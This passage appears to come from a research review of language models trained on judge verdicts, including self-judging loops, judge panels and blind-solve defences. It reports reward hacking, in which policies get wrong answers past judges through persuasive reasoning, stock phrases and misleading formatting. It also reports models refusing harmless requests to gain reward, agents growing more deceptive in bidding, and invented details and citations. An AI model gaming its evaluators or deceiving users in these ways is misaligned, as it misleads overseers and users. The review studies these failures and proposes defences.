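| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 |
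| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 |

The weaker judges accepted more wrong answers once they could read the reasoning. The more knowledgeable judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found mistakes in the reasoning and accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected too many correct ones. Claude rejected 44 per cent of the correct answers when it saw the reasoning, compared with 9 per cent when it didn't.

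In one example, the model was asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" is. It placed the song on the wrong album, then reasoned consistently from there to the wrong name. The weak judges accepted the answer after reading this reasoning. A judge that doesn't know which album the song is on can't check the first step, and it finds nothing wrong with the steps that follow.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning led every judge, including the strong ones, to accept more of them. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because its arguments are plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

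To see what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. With the statements at the beginning, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91 to 61 per cent and GPT-4o's from 49 to 18. With them at the end, the rates fell only to 86 and 39 per cent. Replacing the true statements with false ones usually lowered acceptance further, but more false statements did not consistently lower it more. How smoothly the argument reads, especially at the start, affects the verdict, so a policy can raise its reward by writing smoother arguments.

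A developer who chooses a judge by its overall agreement with the answer key may pick one that misses most errors. With its reasoning on, Qwen3-8B answered 94 per cent of 500 GSM8K problems correctly, leaving 30 wrong answers. When the same model judged the answers without the reasoning, it accepted 12 of the 30 errors but also rejected about a quarter of the correct answers. With the reasoning, it accepted nearly everything, including 26 of the 30 errors. Because so few answers were wrong, its agreement with the answer key still rose from 75 to 95 per cent.

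The judges in this study gave a verdict without first writing any reasoning, so a judge that reasons first might be harder to persuade. Whether a model was judging its own work made little difference. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4 per cent of its own answers when it judged them right after writing them, and 61.7 per cent when it judged the same answers as an outsider reading the reasoning.

### What a policy carries over to new problems

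Zhou audited the policy on problems it hadn't trained on, so the policy must have learned something more general than a list of errors its judge had accepted. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined what carries over to new problems. Yue and Vance trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Answers judged correct earned 1, rejected answers 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

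A policy learned the errors that its judge rewarded, but hardly used them elsewhere. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The researchers also built an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35 per cent of wrong answers, with no pattern for a policy to learn. After a policy was trained against it, the grader accepted about 84 per cent of that policy's wrong answers on the training questions, and 35 to 36 per cent on new ones, the same as chance.

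The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader favored long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A style can be used on any question, whereas a wrong date is useful only for the question it answers.

The trained model also picked up a judge's tendency to reject answers to a whole kind of question. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that the Llama model gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Afterwards, the model answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of the former-state capitals that it had previously known but had not been trained on. When the researchers blocked that phrase, the model gave the right answer for 94 per cent of the capitals it had declined to name.

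The answers in these experiments were a few words long, which leaves little room for argument. Zhou's and Wang's policies wrote out some working, and a habit of presenting work in a way that convinces judges can apply to any word problem. Yue and Vance's results therefore fit Zhou's if the policies learned mainly how to present an answer. With bare factual answers, a judge's mistake in accepting a wrong answer mostly affected only that question, while a mistake in rejecting a correct one could affect a whole category. But the Llama model trained with a lenient judge still gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it trained with the answer key, because it never learned to say that it didn't know.

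### Real gains from a self-assigned reward

Some models do become more correct when trained on their own verdicts. In *RLSR* (2025), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on integration and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The reward used no reference solutions. They report that self-judging performed about as well as training with a formal checker, and that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by self-judging did well enough to qualify for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest.

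The external measure was reliable because a formal checker can determine whether an answer to either kind of problem is correct. The study differs from Zhou's in its task and its judge.

Countdown answers are easy to check and hard to find. To check that $(25-5)\times 4+3$ makes 83, a judge does three small calculations and confirms that the puzzle allows those numbers. Integrals are similar, because differentiating a proposed answer is usually much easier than finding it. Simonds and colleagues say their method works because of this difference between finding and checking. A GSM8K answer is just a number such as 41, and a judge can't check it without solving the problem again. Zhou's judge had no such advantage, and its output format pushed it to give a score before doing any work.

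The judge in *RLSR* was also a frozen copy of the model, and it saw only the final answer that the policy placed between tags. If weak judges accept more errors because they read the reasoning, as Tu and colleagues found, then hiding the reasoning should remove much of the policy's opportunity to persuade the judge.

Even so, Simonds and colleagues found that small models were poor judges, and policies quickly learned to get wrong answers past them with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. GPT-4o resisted these attempts under several prompts. The researchers suggest that judges may become reliable faster than policies learn to exploit them, at least in formal reasoning. That may be true of puzzles whose answers a judge can check by calculation, but a judge can't check writing that way. On writing tasks, policies in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study got top marks from a 120-billion-parameter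 judge for refusing harmless requests.

No one has yet run Zhou's loop on Countdown, or tried a frozen judge that sees only the final answer on GSM8K with reasoning suppressed. Either experiment would help show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from what the judge can see. If the task matters most, hiding the working would not make the GSM8K judge reliable, because the judge would still have to solve each problem to check the answer.

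## Do models become less truthful or less honest over the rounds?

Several teams have run the same truthfulness test after each round, and the scores mostly rise. In four of the six runs, accuracy on grade-school mathematics ended lower than it started, in one case by only a point. Nobody appears to have published honesty measurements from each round, so the evidence on honesty comes from single training runs and from agents whose weights never changed.

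### TruthfulQA scores by round

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Three papers report scores on it and on GSM8K after every round because both tests were part of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of six benchmarks.

One is the paper by Liu and colleagues, who trained OpenChat 3.5 against a fixed reward model and penalised length in the second and third rounds. Another is *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds. Its fixed judge was PairRM, a small model (0.4 billion parameters) that compares two answers at a time. In each round the policy wrote five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest average scores for each prompt formed a pair. The researchers tried DPO, IPO and their own loss, SPPO, and also ran SPPO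 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The third paper, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), introduced SPIN, the method that needs no judge. Training started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and the chosen answers came from a public dataset that OpenAI's Turbo models generated.

| Run | Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
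| OpenChat, DPO with length penalty | TruthfulQA | 52.5 | 55.1 | 57.9 | 57.6 | |
| | GSM8K | 72.0 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 65.8 | |
| Mistral, DPO | TruthfulQA | 66.9 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 67.9 | |
| | GSM8K | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | |
| Mistral, IPO | TruthfulQA | 66.9 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 67.1 | |
| | GSM8K | 41.9 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 37.5 | |
| Mistral, SPPO | TruthfulQA | 66.9 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 70.0 | |
| | GSM8K | 41.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 42.7 | |
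| Llama 3, SPPO | TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | |
| | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 | |
| Mistral, SPIN (no judge) | TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 49.2 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| | GSM8K | 26.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 38.1 | 39.0 |

TruthfulQA scores rose in all six runs, although the IPO run gained only 0.3 points. Preference training seems to raise this score whoever supplies the labels, so the gains shouldn't be credited to the judges. The largest gain, 11 points, came from SPIN, which has no judge. Another pass of supervised training on the same data raised that model's score by less than a point, so SPIN's gain came from contrasting the target answers with the model's own. One ordinary round of DPO on answers ranked by GPT-4 took the same starting model to 55.2, about where SPIN levelled off.

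SPIN's flat results in the last two rounds are also hard to interpret, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for both rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last. The model may have reached its limit, or the new settings may just have kept training from changing it much.

### The fall in mathematics

The largest GSM8K losses are too large to be due to chance. Mistral solved about 100 fewer of the 1,319 problems after its third round of DPO than after its second, and OpenChat solved about 96 fewer after its second round than after its first. In the OpenChat run, the judge's average score for the training answers rose over the three rounds, from −6.57 to −5.28 to −4.31, so a developer relying on those scores would have seen steady progress.

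OpenChat's second round introduced a length penalty and was also the first round in which the model trained on its own answers, since the first had used pairs from an existing dataset. The model in the Mistral DPO run also got worse at mathematics, without a length penalty, so a penalty is not needed to produce the fall. The penalty may still have contributed in the OpenChat run by discouraging the model from writing out its working.

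*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* puts the declines down to a possible "alignment tax", meaning that training towards human preferences can cost a model other abilities. That names the problem without explaining why SPPO suffered less from it than DPO did. The two losses suggest a reason. As an earlier example showed, DPO depends only on the gap between the chosen answer's implicit reward, $a$, and the rejected one's, $b$. SPPO sets a target for each of them. With a clear winner, its loss is

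$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2$$

Moving from $a=0.5$, $b=-0.5$ to $a=-1$, $b=-2$ leaves the DPO loss unchanged, although the policy has become less likely to write the answer the judge preferred. The same move raises the SPPO loss from 0 to 4.5, because SPPO penalises moving either answer's probability away from a target. The paper argues that this makes SPPO more effective when there are few pairs per prompt. It may also have protected accuracy on mathematics, but no experiment isolated that effect. The team chose the training settings for all three methods by PairRM's win rate on held-out prompts, without checking accuracy.

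### What the multiple-choice score can show

The leaderboard's version of TruthfulQA uses a measure called MC2, which doesn't require the model to write an answer. Each question comes with a list of true and false answers. The evaluators compute how likely the model is to produce each one, and the score is the true answers' share of the total probability.

Suppose the question is what happens to swallowed chewing gum. The true answers on the list have a combined probability of 0.003, and the false ones, such as the claim that it stays in the stomach for seven years, have 0.002. The score is the true answers' share of the total, which is 60 per cent. If training then makes every listed answer ten times less likely, the score is still 60 per cent, although the chance that the model writes something not on the list has risen from 99.5 to 99.95 per cent.

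A rise in MC2 is evidence that a model ranks the truth further above a familiar misconception. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to accuracy (what the model believes) than to truthfulness (what it asserts). It is not evidence about honesty, because the model makes no statement that could contradict its belief. Style may also affect the score. If the true answers on the lists are worded more cautiously than the false ones, a model that has learned to sound cautious will score higher without knowing anything new.

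TruthfulQA also does not measure truthfulness in longer answers. Answers from the Mistral IPO run grew from 1,676 characters to 2,760 over the three rounds, but claims in the added text could not affect its TruthfulQA score. On Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the fact itself, the first Self-Rewarding model got worse each round.

Zhou used TruthfulQA as a control for the GSM8K experiments in which the judge came to accept nearly everything. Qwen3-4B began with 89.3 per cent of its answers truthful, and the judge–truth gap was −4.1 points, so the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true. The truthfulness score is far above those in the table, which suggests a different form of the test, but Zhou doesn't say which.

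This is reassuring about the average but gives little information about the errors. At that accuracy, the gap could not have exceeded 10.7 points. Zhou gives no false-positive rate for this test, and the reported gap is compatible with very different ones. Assuming accuracy stayed at 89.3 per cent, a judge that accepted 95 per cent of the true answers must have accepted about 3 per cent of the false ones, while a judge that accepted 90 per cent of the true answers must have accepted about 45 per cent of the false ones. On harder questions, the second judge would accept many false answers that a policy could exploit.

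### Free-text answers and invented detail

The SPIN paper includes some free-text answers from successive rounds. One prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. In the target answer, the writer claims to have no access to the latest data and recommends official sources.

Before training, the model claimed that "the given material" showed Horsham growing faster than nearby towns, though the prompt contained no such material. After the first round, it said it had no access to the latest data, then described a prosperous town and named a pharmaceutical company based there. After the third, it gave the same disclaimer, then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC, with projected growth of 2.3 per cent a year for Horsham and 2.8 per cent for the South East.

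The paper presents its examples as improvements, and this one is an improvement in one respect, because the model learned to admit the limits of its data. But it seems to have learned to say this as a stock opening. The figures that follow are far more specific than anything in the target answer, and the paper doesn't check whether the PwC report exists. If the figures are made up, the last answer is the most misleading of the three, because the disclaimer, the source and the precise figures give readers good reason to trust it. The model's TruthfulQA score rose by 11 points over the same rounds.

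Another example from the same paper showed the opposite change. Asked how people in Southampton commute, an earlier version of the model gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which the researchers suspect were hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The next version described the options without numbers. The researchers picked both examples, so neither shows how common such changes are.

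*FLAME* (2024), a paper on training for factual accuracy, argues that training for helpfulness inevitably encourages hallucination because it pushes models towards long and detailed answers. Its own models instead declined to answer unfamiliar questions or gave less detail. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds that the labels can also contribute, because annotators often prefer fluent or confident answers that are wrong. Neither paper studies training over repeated rounds.

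Adding detail can add false claims. Suppose a short biography makes 20 claims, of which 18 are true. Training doubles its length, and since the model has already used the facts it knows best, only 14 of the 20 new claims are true. The number of false claims rises from two to eight. A judge that can't check the new claims would favor the fuller answer, so each round would reward adding more claims.

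Length control would remove the extra claims, but it wouldn't necessarily make the remaining ones more accurate. Under a fixed word limit, a policy can still get a better judgement by replacing a vague claim with a precise one. The Horsham answer became shorter and more specific at once, going from about 105 words after the first round to about 75 in the version with the PwC figures. Steady length didn't prevent a decline in the OpenChat run, where answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout while the model's mathematics got worse. To settle this, one would have to count the true and false claims in a model's answers after every round, with and without length control. None of the repeated-training papers discussed here did so.

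### Approval without correctness

People can be fooled in much the same way as the judges in the previous section. Zhou cites two earlier papers on this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that both people and preference models sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer to a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. This second result concerns human evaluators, so it applies to self-judging rounds only by analogy, but it weakens the hope that human ratings are always a safe outside measure.

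A legal experiment shows another way a score can rise without better answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on yes-or-no legal questions. They scored each answer with a formula instead of a judge model. The formula combined the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length (0.3), each measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average. The score did not depend on whether the answer was right. They prompted the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

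The table gives the results on 320 test questions from 16 legal tasks. The row for wrong answers is calculated from the other figures.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

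Accuracy collapsed because the model largely stopped answering questions. It also gave far fewer wrong answers, so it improved by the narrowest measure of truthfulness. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose, but that result is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, this accuracy fell from 54.2 to 20.0 per cent, with only five answers in the final count.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that refusing to commit is the best response to such a reward. The proof is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that a model can write equally long, citation-heavy text with or without a final answer, in which case the reward is about the same either way. If anything, answering scores slightly higher, since the paper's figures imply that each extra word adds about 0.0045 points until the length reward reaches its cap, so the two words "Answer: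 Yes" would add about 0.009. Never answering does beat a policy that sometimes replies with just "Answer: Yes", but only because that reply is short.

The limit on answer length probably explains more. Answers were capped at 256 tokens, but the formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Answers grew from 136 tokens near the start to an average of 250 over the second half of training, so an answer line at the end would often have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just reached the limit, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this.

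The result therefore doesn't establish that the model learned to be evasive, but it raises a problem for measuring honesty. The untrained model was right half the time on yes-or-no questions, no better than chance, yet gave a definite answer to 90 per cent of them. An honest model with that accuracy would have told the user it was unsure. The trained model didn't do so either. It left out the conclusion and added more of the features that make legal advice look reliable, such as citations, which rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer. A test that scores only stated answers would count the missing conclusions as caution.

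The citations are doubtful. On the smaller test set, a program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers, and five were "Boxx v. Long". All 12 passed an automatic plausibility check, which accepts any case name if each party's name has at least three characters. Some may be real cases whose names the program shortened, so Sahoo and Shenk don't call them invented without searching a legal database.

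They also built a score for how lawyerly an answer looks, to warn of this kind of exploitation. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already pushing up, so after training it was near its maximum for almost every answer, right or wrong, and could detect little.

The study measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476 in training. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 44.0 to 33.3 per cent, while the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. This suggests how quickly a bad reward can do harm. But the decline happened within one continuous run, with one random seed and a fixed formula as the reward, so it can't show what would happen if a model judged itself over several rounds.

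### Agents that revise their instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents drift towards deception as they "evolve". The agents' weights did not change. Each agent followed written instructions in a bidding session, reflected on how it went and rewrote the instructions once. The researchers chose a single revision to isolate the immediate effect of one session.

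This set-up comes closer to measuring honesty than any other in this section. Two agents bid for a client's contract. Each has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines, so it knows the facts when it makes a claim. The client sees only what the bidders say, much as a reference-free judge sees only the answer. An auditor with access to the profiles counts the false claims. GPT-4o played both client and auditor, and the researchers found that its audits agreed closely with human annotations.

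The six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were already deceptive before any revision. When their instructions didn't mention deception, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-turn sessions. Since that percentage could rise only a little, the change was mainly in the number of false claims an agent made and how much of the conversation they filled. When the instructions allowed deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won 12 per cent of bids before the revision and 56 per cent after it, and its false claims also became more numerous and filled more of the conversation.

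More lying didn't always win more contracts. In multi-turn sessions between Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2, the reported win rate was 66 per cent with permission to deceive and 80 per cent without it, although permission raised the number of false claims per session from 3.1 to 4.2. The revised instructions may have improved Qwen3-Max's selling in several ways, and false claims may have been only one of them.

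Ying and colleagues show that when a client can't check claims, a model reflecting on its losses tends to choose more effective persuasion over more accuracy. They describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that persists because no alternative can displace it, but a single revision can't establish that. A self-judging loop creates a similar incentive, but training has to find the strategy by trial and error. The result stays in the weights, whereas an agent's instructions can be deleted. Zhou also cites Pan, He and colleagues (2024), who found inflated scores when one model repeatedly revised and graded the same work, so a judge can be misled over successive attempts even when the writer isn't being trained.

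### Honesty, calibration and sycophancy at each round

No published run of repeated training on a judge's verdicts appears to report tests of honesty, sycophancy or calibration for every round. Researchers could test honesty by running the MASK benchmark on each round's model, sycophancy by asking the model the same questions with and without the user's opinion, and calibration by checking whether the model is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 80 per cent sure. The nearest claim is in Sahoo's *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), cited by Sahoo and Shenk, which argues that deliberately training a model to be sycophantic breaks its estimates of its own uncertainty.

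There is a theoretical reason to expect calibration to worsen. In the earlier example of two answers and a moving reference, the policy writes the judge's favored answer more often after every round. Suppose that one of the two answers to each question is correct, and that the judge favors it on 60 per cent of questions.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the policy gives the favored answer (%) | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 |
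| How often the favored answer is correct (%) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy of the policy's answers (%) | 50 | 55 | 58 | 59 |

In the example, accuracy rises in every round, so reporting only accuracy would make the training look successful. But by the third round the policy gives one answer 95 per cent of the time when that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Since the first round the judge has repeated the same opinion without new evidence, and the policy has become more confident in it each time. The example treats the frequency of an answer as confidence, whereas a user sees only the words. In practice, the models trained on majority votes also ended up giving one fixed answer whether or not it was right.

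Because these measurements don't exist, the flat or rising scores in the published runs don't show that the models stayed honest. AlpacaEval, GSM8K and multiple-choice TruthfulQA would give the same result for a model that hid its doubts as for one that stated them. The MASK results on finished models, where greater accuracy went with slightly lower honesty, are a reason not to infer honesty from accuracy.

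The missing data doesn't support the opposite claim either. When GSM8K accuracy falls, the model may have lost the ability to solve the problems, or it may have learned a way of presenting answers that leads to mistakes. Neither requires it to say something it has reason to disbelieve. SPIN's disclaimers show that training can also teach a model to admit ignorance when the target answers do, but that training had no judge. None of the runs with a judge included a test of whether the judge gave credit for admitting doubt.

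## Which changes to the judging keep the reward tied to the truth?

The most reliable defence so far is to make the judge work out its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can check whether the two answers match. Combining several judges delays exploitation but doesn't stop it. Training an opponent to criticise the answers delayed it for longer on competition mathematics. No defence for open-ended writing has yet passed a comparable test.

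A good defence keeps the false-positive rate low while the policy trains against the defended judge. A low rate on a fixed set of wrong answers isn't enough, because training changes which wrong answers the policy gives. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the policy answers 100 problems twice every ten training steps, and the researchers count the wrong answers that fit a known pattern of exploitation and that the judge accepts. They measure the rise in this number from the start of training, so the judge's initial mistakes don't count as exploitation.

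The same work shows that a weak judge can appear robust by luck. As a positive control, the researchers trained one policy against a judge they expected to be exploitable. Only 5 of 76,800 sampled answers fitted the patterns they were tracking, and exploitation never became common. A run without exploitation may therefore mean only that the policy hasn't found the judge's weakness.

### Averaging several reward models

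If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?*, using T5 language models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They pre-trained five copies at each size, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. This gave 25 reward models at each size, which were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data. They disagreed much more about answers a policy wrote after training against one of them, especially if they came from different pre-training runs.

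Groups of five models from different pre-training runs made the best judges. When the researchers used judges to pick the best of many summaries, the pick beat an ordinary summary 90 per cent of the time with such a group, 87.3 per cent with five models from one pre-training run, and 85.3 per cent with a single model. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point, and quality then fell with many single-model judges but rarely with groups from different pre-training runs.

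The groups still failed when all their members rewarded the same fault, because averaging can't correct an error that every member makes. About 8 per cent of the assistant's answers in the human preference data were lists, but after training against the group, about half were. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward instead measured whether a summary agreed with its source, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

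*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reached the more optimistic conclusion that ensembles remove the need to stop training early. Its policies stayed stable for 10,000 steps even though 25 per cent of the reward models' training labels were noisy. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that its labels were synthetic, while theirs came from people. Human preferences include tendencies, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, that all the reward models can learn and exaggerate.

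### Three judges that must all agree

Zhou tested a stricter rule on the GSM8K answers from the self-judging experiments. An answer passed only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted it. In the mildest of three runs, the rule passed 55 per cent of wrong answers after the policy had trained against its own judgements, up from 44 per cent before training. It passed only 64 per cent of correct answers in that run, so it barely separated them from wrong ones. Across the three runs, it passed an average of 65 per cent of wrong answers after training.

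The policy in that experiment had trained only against its own judge. Zhou then used the three judges' unanimous verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent on the 128-problem audit, and accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 56 per cent.

The judges on a panel can also share the opposite error. Yue and Vance found that a panel whose members share the same doubt doesn't prevent the kind of refusals that a single strict judge had taught.

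### Why judges make the same mistakes

Zhou explains the failure with a simple model. Give every wrong answer a plausibility $s$, and let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts an answer of that plausibility. The model assumes that all the judges respond to the same $s$, that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as $s$ rises, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent. The false-positive rate of a unanimous panel of three is then

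$$F_{\text{all}} = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\bigr] \;\ge\; F_1F_2F_3$$

where $F_i$ is judge $i$'s own false-positive rate and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over wrong answers.

Requiring three judges to agree catches fewer wrong answers when the judges tend to accept the same ones. Suppose half the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50 per cent of wrong answers overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5 per cent of the time, but because they mostly accept wrong answers from the same half, they do so 36.5 per cent of the time. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate rises to 73 per cent. Majority votes and averages have the same problem, because under either rule an extra acceptance never turns a pass into a rejection.

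The inequality only sets a minimum for the panel's false-positive rate, so panels may still help. A panel that must be unanimous never passes more wrong answers than its strictest member would alone. In Zhou's data, the panel passed 44 per cent of wrong answers before training and 55 per cent after it. Independent judges with the same individual rates would have passed 24 and 47 per cent. After training, then, most of the panel's failure came from how lenient each judge had become with the new errors, and overlap between the judges added only 8 points.

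The assumption most open to doubt is that plausibility has a single scale. A judge that runs a program or knows the relevant fact can reject an answer that the other judges rate as entirely plausible. The argument doesn't apply to a panel with such a judge, as long as that judge rejects the errors the policy can reach.

### Telling the judge a few answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same weakness in a panel that averages its scores. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and rewarded each solution by the logarithm of the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, nearly matching training with an answer key. Self-judging can therefore improve accuracy greatly at first, at least for a policy that writes out its solutions.

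With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions increasingly contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the policy's own judgement with those of three frozen models from other developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

The remedy that worked was showing the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw 10 per cent of the answers and declined only slightly when it saw 1 per cent.

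Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. If a stock phrase raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 per cent, the reward rises by about 0.1. If the judge can see that the answer is wrong, and its probability of "Yes" drops to 1 in 20,000, the reward is about −10. One such penalty in a hundred problems cancels the gain on the other 99. If the reward had ranged only from 0 to 1, that 1 per cent would probably have had far less effect. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation, and they measured accuracy and reward over training but not the false-positive rate.

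### Making the judge answer first

A judge without an answer key can write its own. Zhou compared four ways for Qwen3-4B to mark the errors that the policy made after training:

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the answer it reads | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Scores it after instructions to solve the problem and reject if unsure | 71.9% | 128 |
| Writes its own answer, then accepts only a match | 1.2% | 128 |
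| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepts only a match | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The second row is the *recompute* prompt, the third is *commit-first* judging and the fourth is *blind-solve* judging. In the earlier problem about three people's drawings, an ordinary judge accepted 31 as the total. A commit-first judge has to write 41 before it compares the totals, and 41 doesn't match 31.

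With blind solving, the judge also accepted 97 per cent of the correct answers. Commit-first judging worked for Llama-3.1-8B too, which accepted only 3.5 per cent of the wrong answers when it had to answer first.

Zhou concludes that the judge's independence from the policy's answer is what matters, and that the second and third rows differ only in whether the judge commits first. But the rows also differ in other ways, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. A commit-first judge accepts answers by exact match instead of by score. It probably also had more room to reason, since it reached the correct answer 97 per cent of the time, while the same model solves only 21 per cent of these problems in the format that suppresses its reasoning. In the experiments with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the blind solver had its reasoning mode on and could write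 2,048. An ordinary judge with the same room to reason might also have caught many more errors.

### Why the false-positive rate has a ceiling

Let $A$ be the policy's answer and $S$ the judge's own, and suppose the judge accepts only when $S = A$. If $A$ is wrong and the judge accepts it, then $S$ must be wrong too. The false-positive rate $F$ therefore can't exceed the share of these problems that the judge gets wrong:

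$$F = P(S = A \mid A \text{ wrong}) \;\le\; P(S \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = 1 - c$$

Here $c$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the GSM8K problems when it could reason, which gives a ceiling of about 7 per cent. The observed rate was lower because the judge has to make the *same* mistake as the policy, and two wrong answers to one problem usually differ.

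This step holds even if the judge has seen the policy's answer. Independence matters when a developer measures $c$ by having the judge solve problems alone. If reading a wrong answer makes the judge more likely to repeat it, the measured accuracy is higher than the judge's accuracy when grading, and the real ceiling is above the calculated one. A false-positive rate above the calculated ceiling, such as the recompute prompt's 72 per cent, shows that the judge isn't comparing the policy's answer with one it reached independently. The rate can't show whether the policy's answer swayed the judge while it was solving the problem or the judge never solved it.

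The ceiling also depends on which problems the judge gets wrong. Zhou's policy missed about 80 per cent of the problems, so the judge's accuracy on those problems was close to its overall accuracy. But if a policy solves 90 of 100 problems and the judge solves 93, all seven of the judge's errors could be among the ten problems the policy misses, and the ceiling would be 70 per cent.

### Training against a judge that solves the problem

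Zhou repeated the self-judging loop with the blind-solve verdict as the reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training, so the true acceptance rate is very likely below 1 per cent. On the same problems, the ordinary judge had come to accept 89 per cent of wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat under the blind-solve reward, much as it had with ordinary judging.

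A Gemma-3-12B policy gave similar results with Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. In three runs, the solver accepted about 0.5 per cent of wrong answers, and its acceptance rate stayed almost equal to the policy's accuracy. However, only two of the three matching runs with an ordinary judge had shown any exploitation, so only two of the comparisons test whether the blind solver prevents it.

These runs were short, and their setup was unusually favourable to the defence. The policy was prevented from reasoning before it answered, while the judge could reason, so the judge was far better at the task and unlikely to make the same mistakes. If the policy and judge had the same ability, blind solving would reward an answer for matching another attempt by the same model. That is close to the majority-vote reward, under which some models learned to give every problem the same answer. The ceiling would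 still hold, but it would offer little protection as the judge's own accuracy fell.

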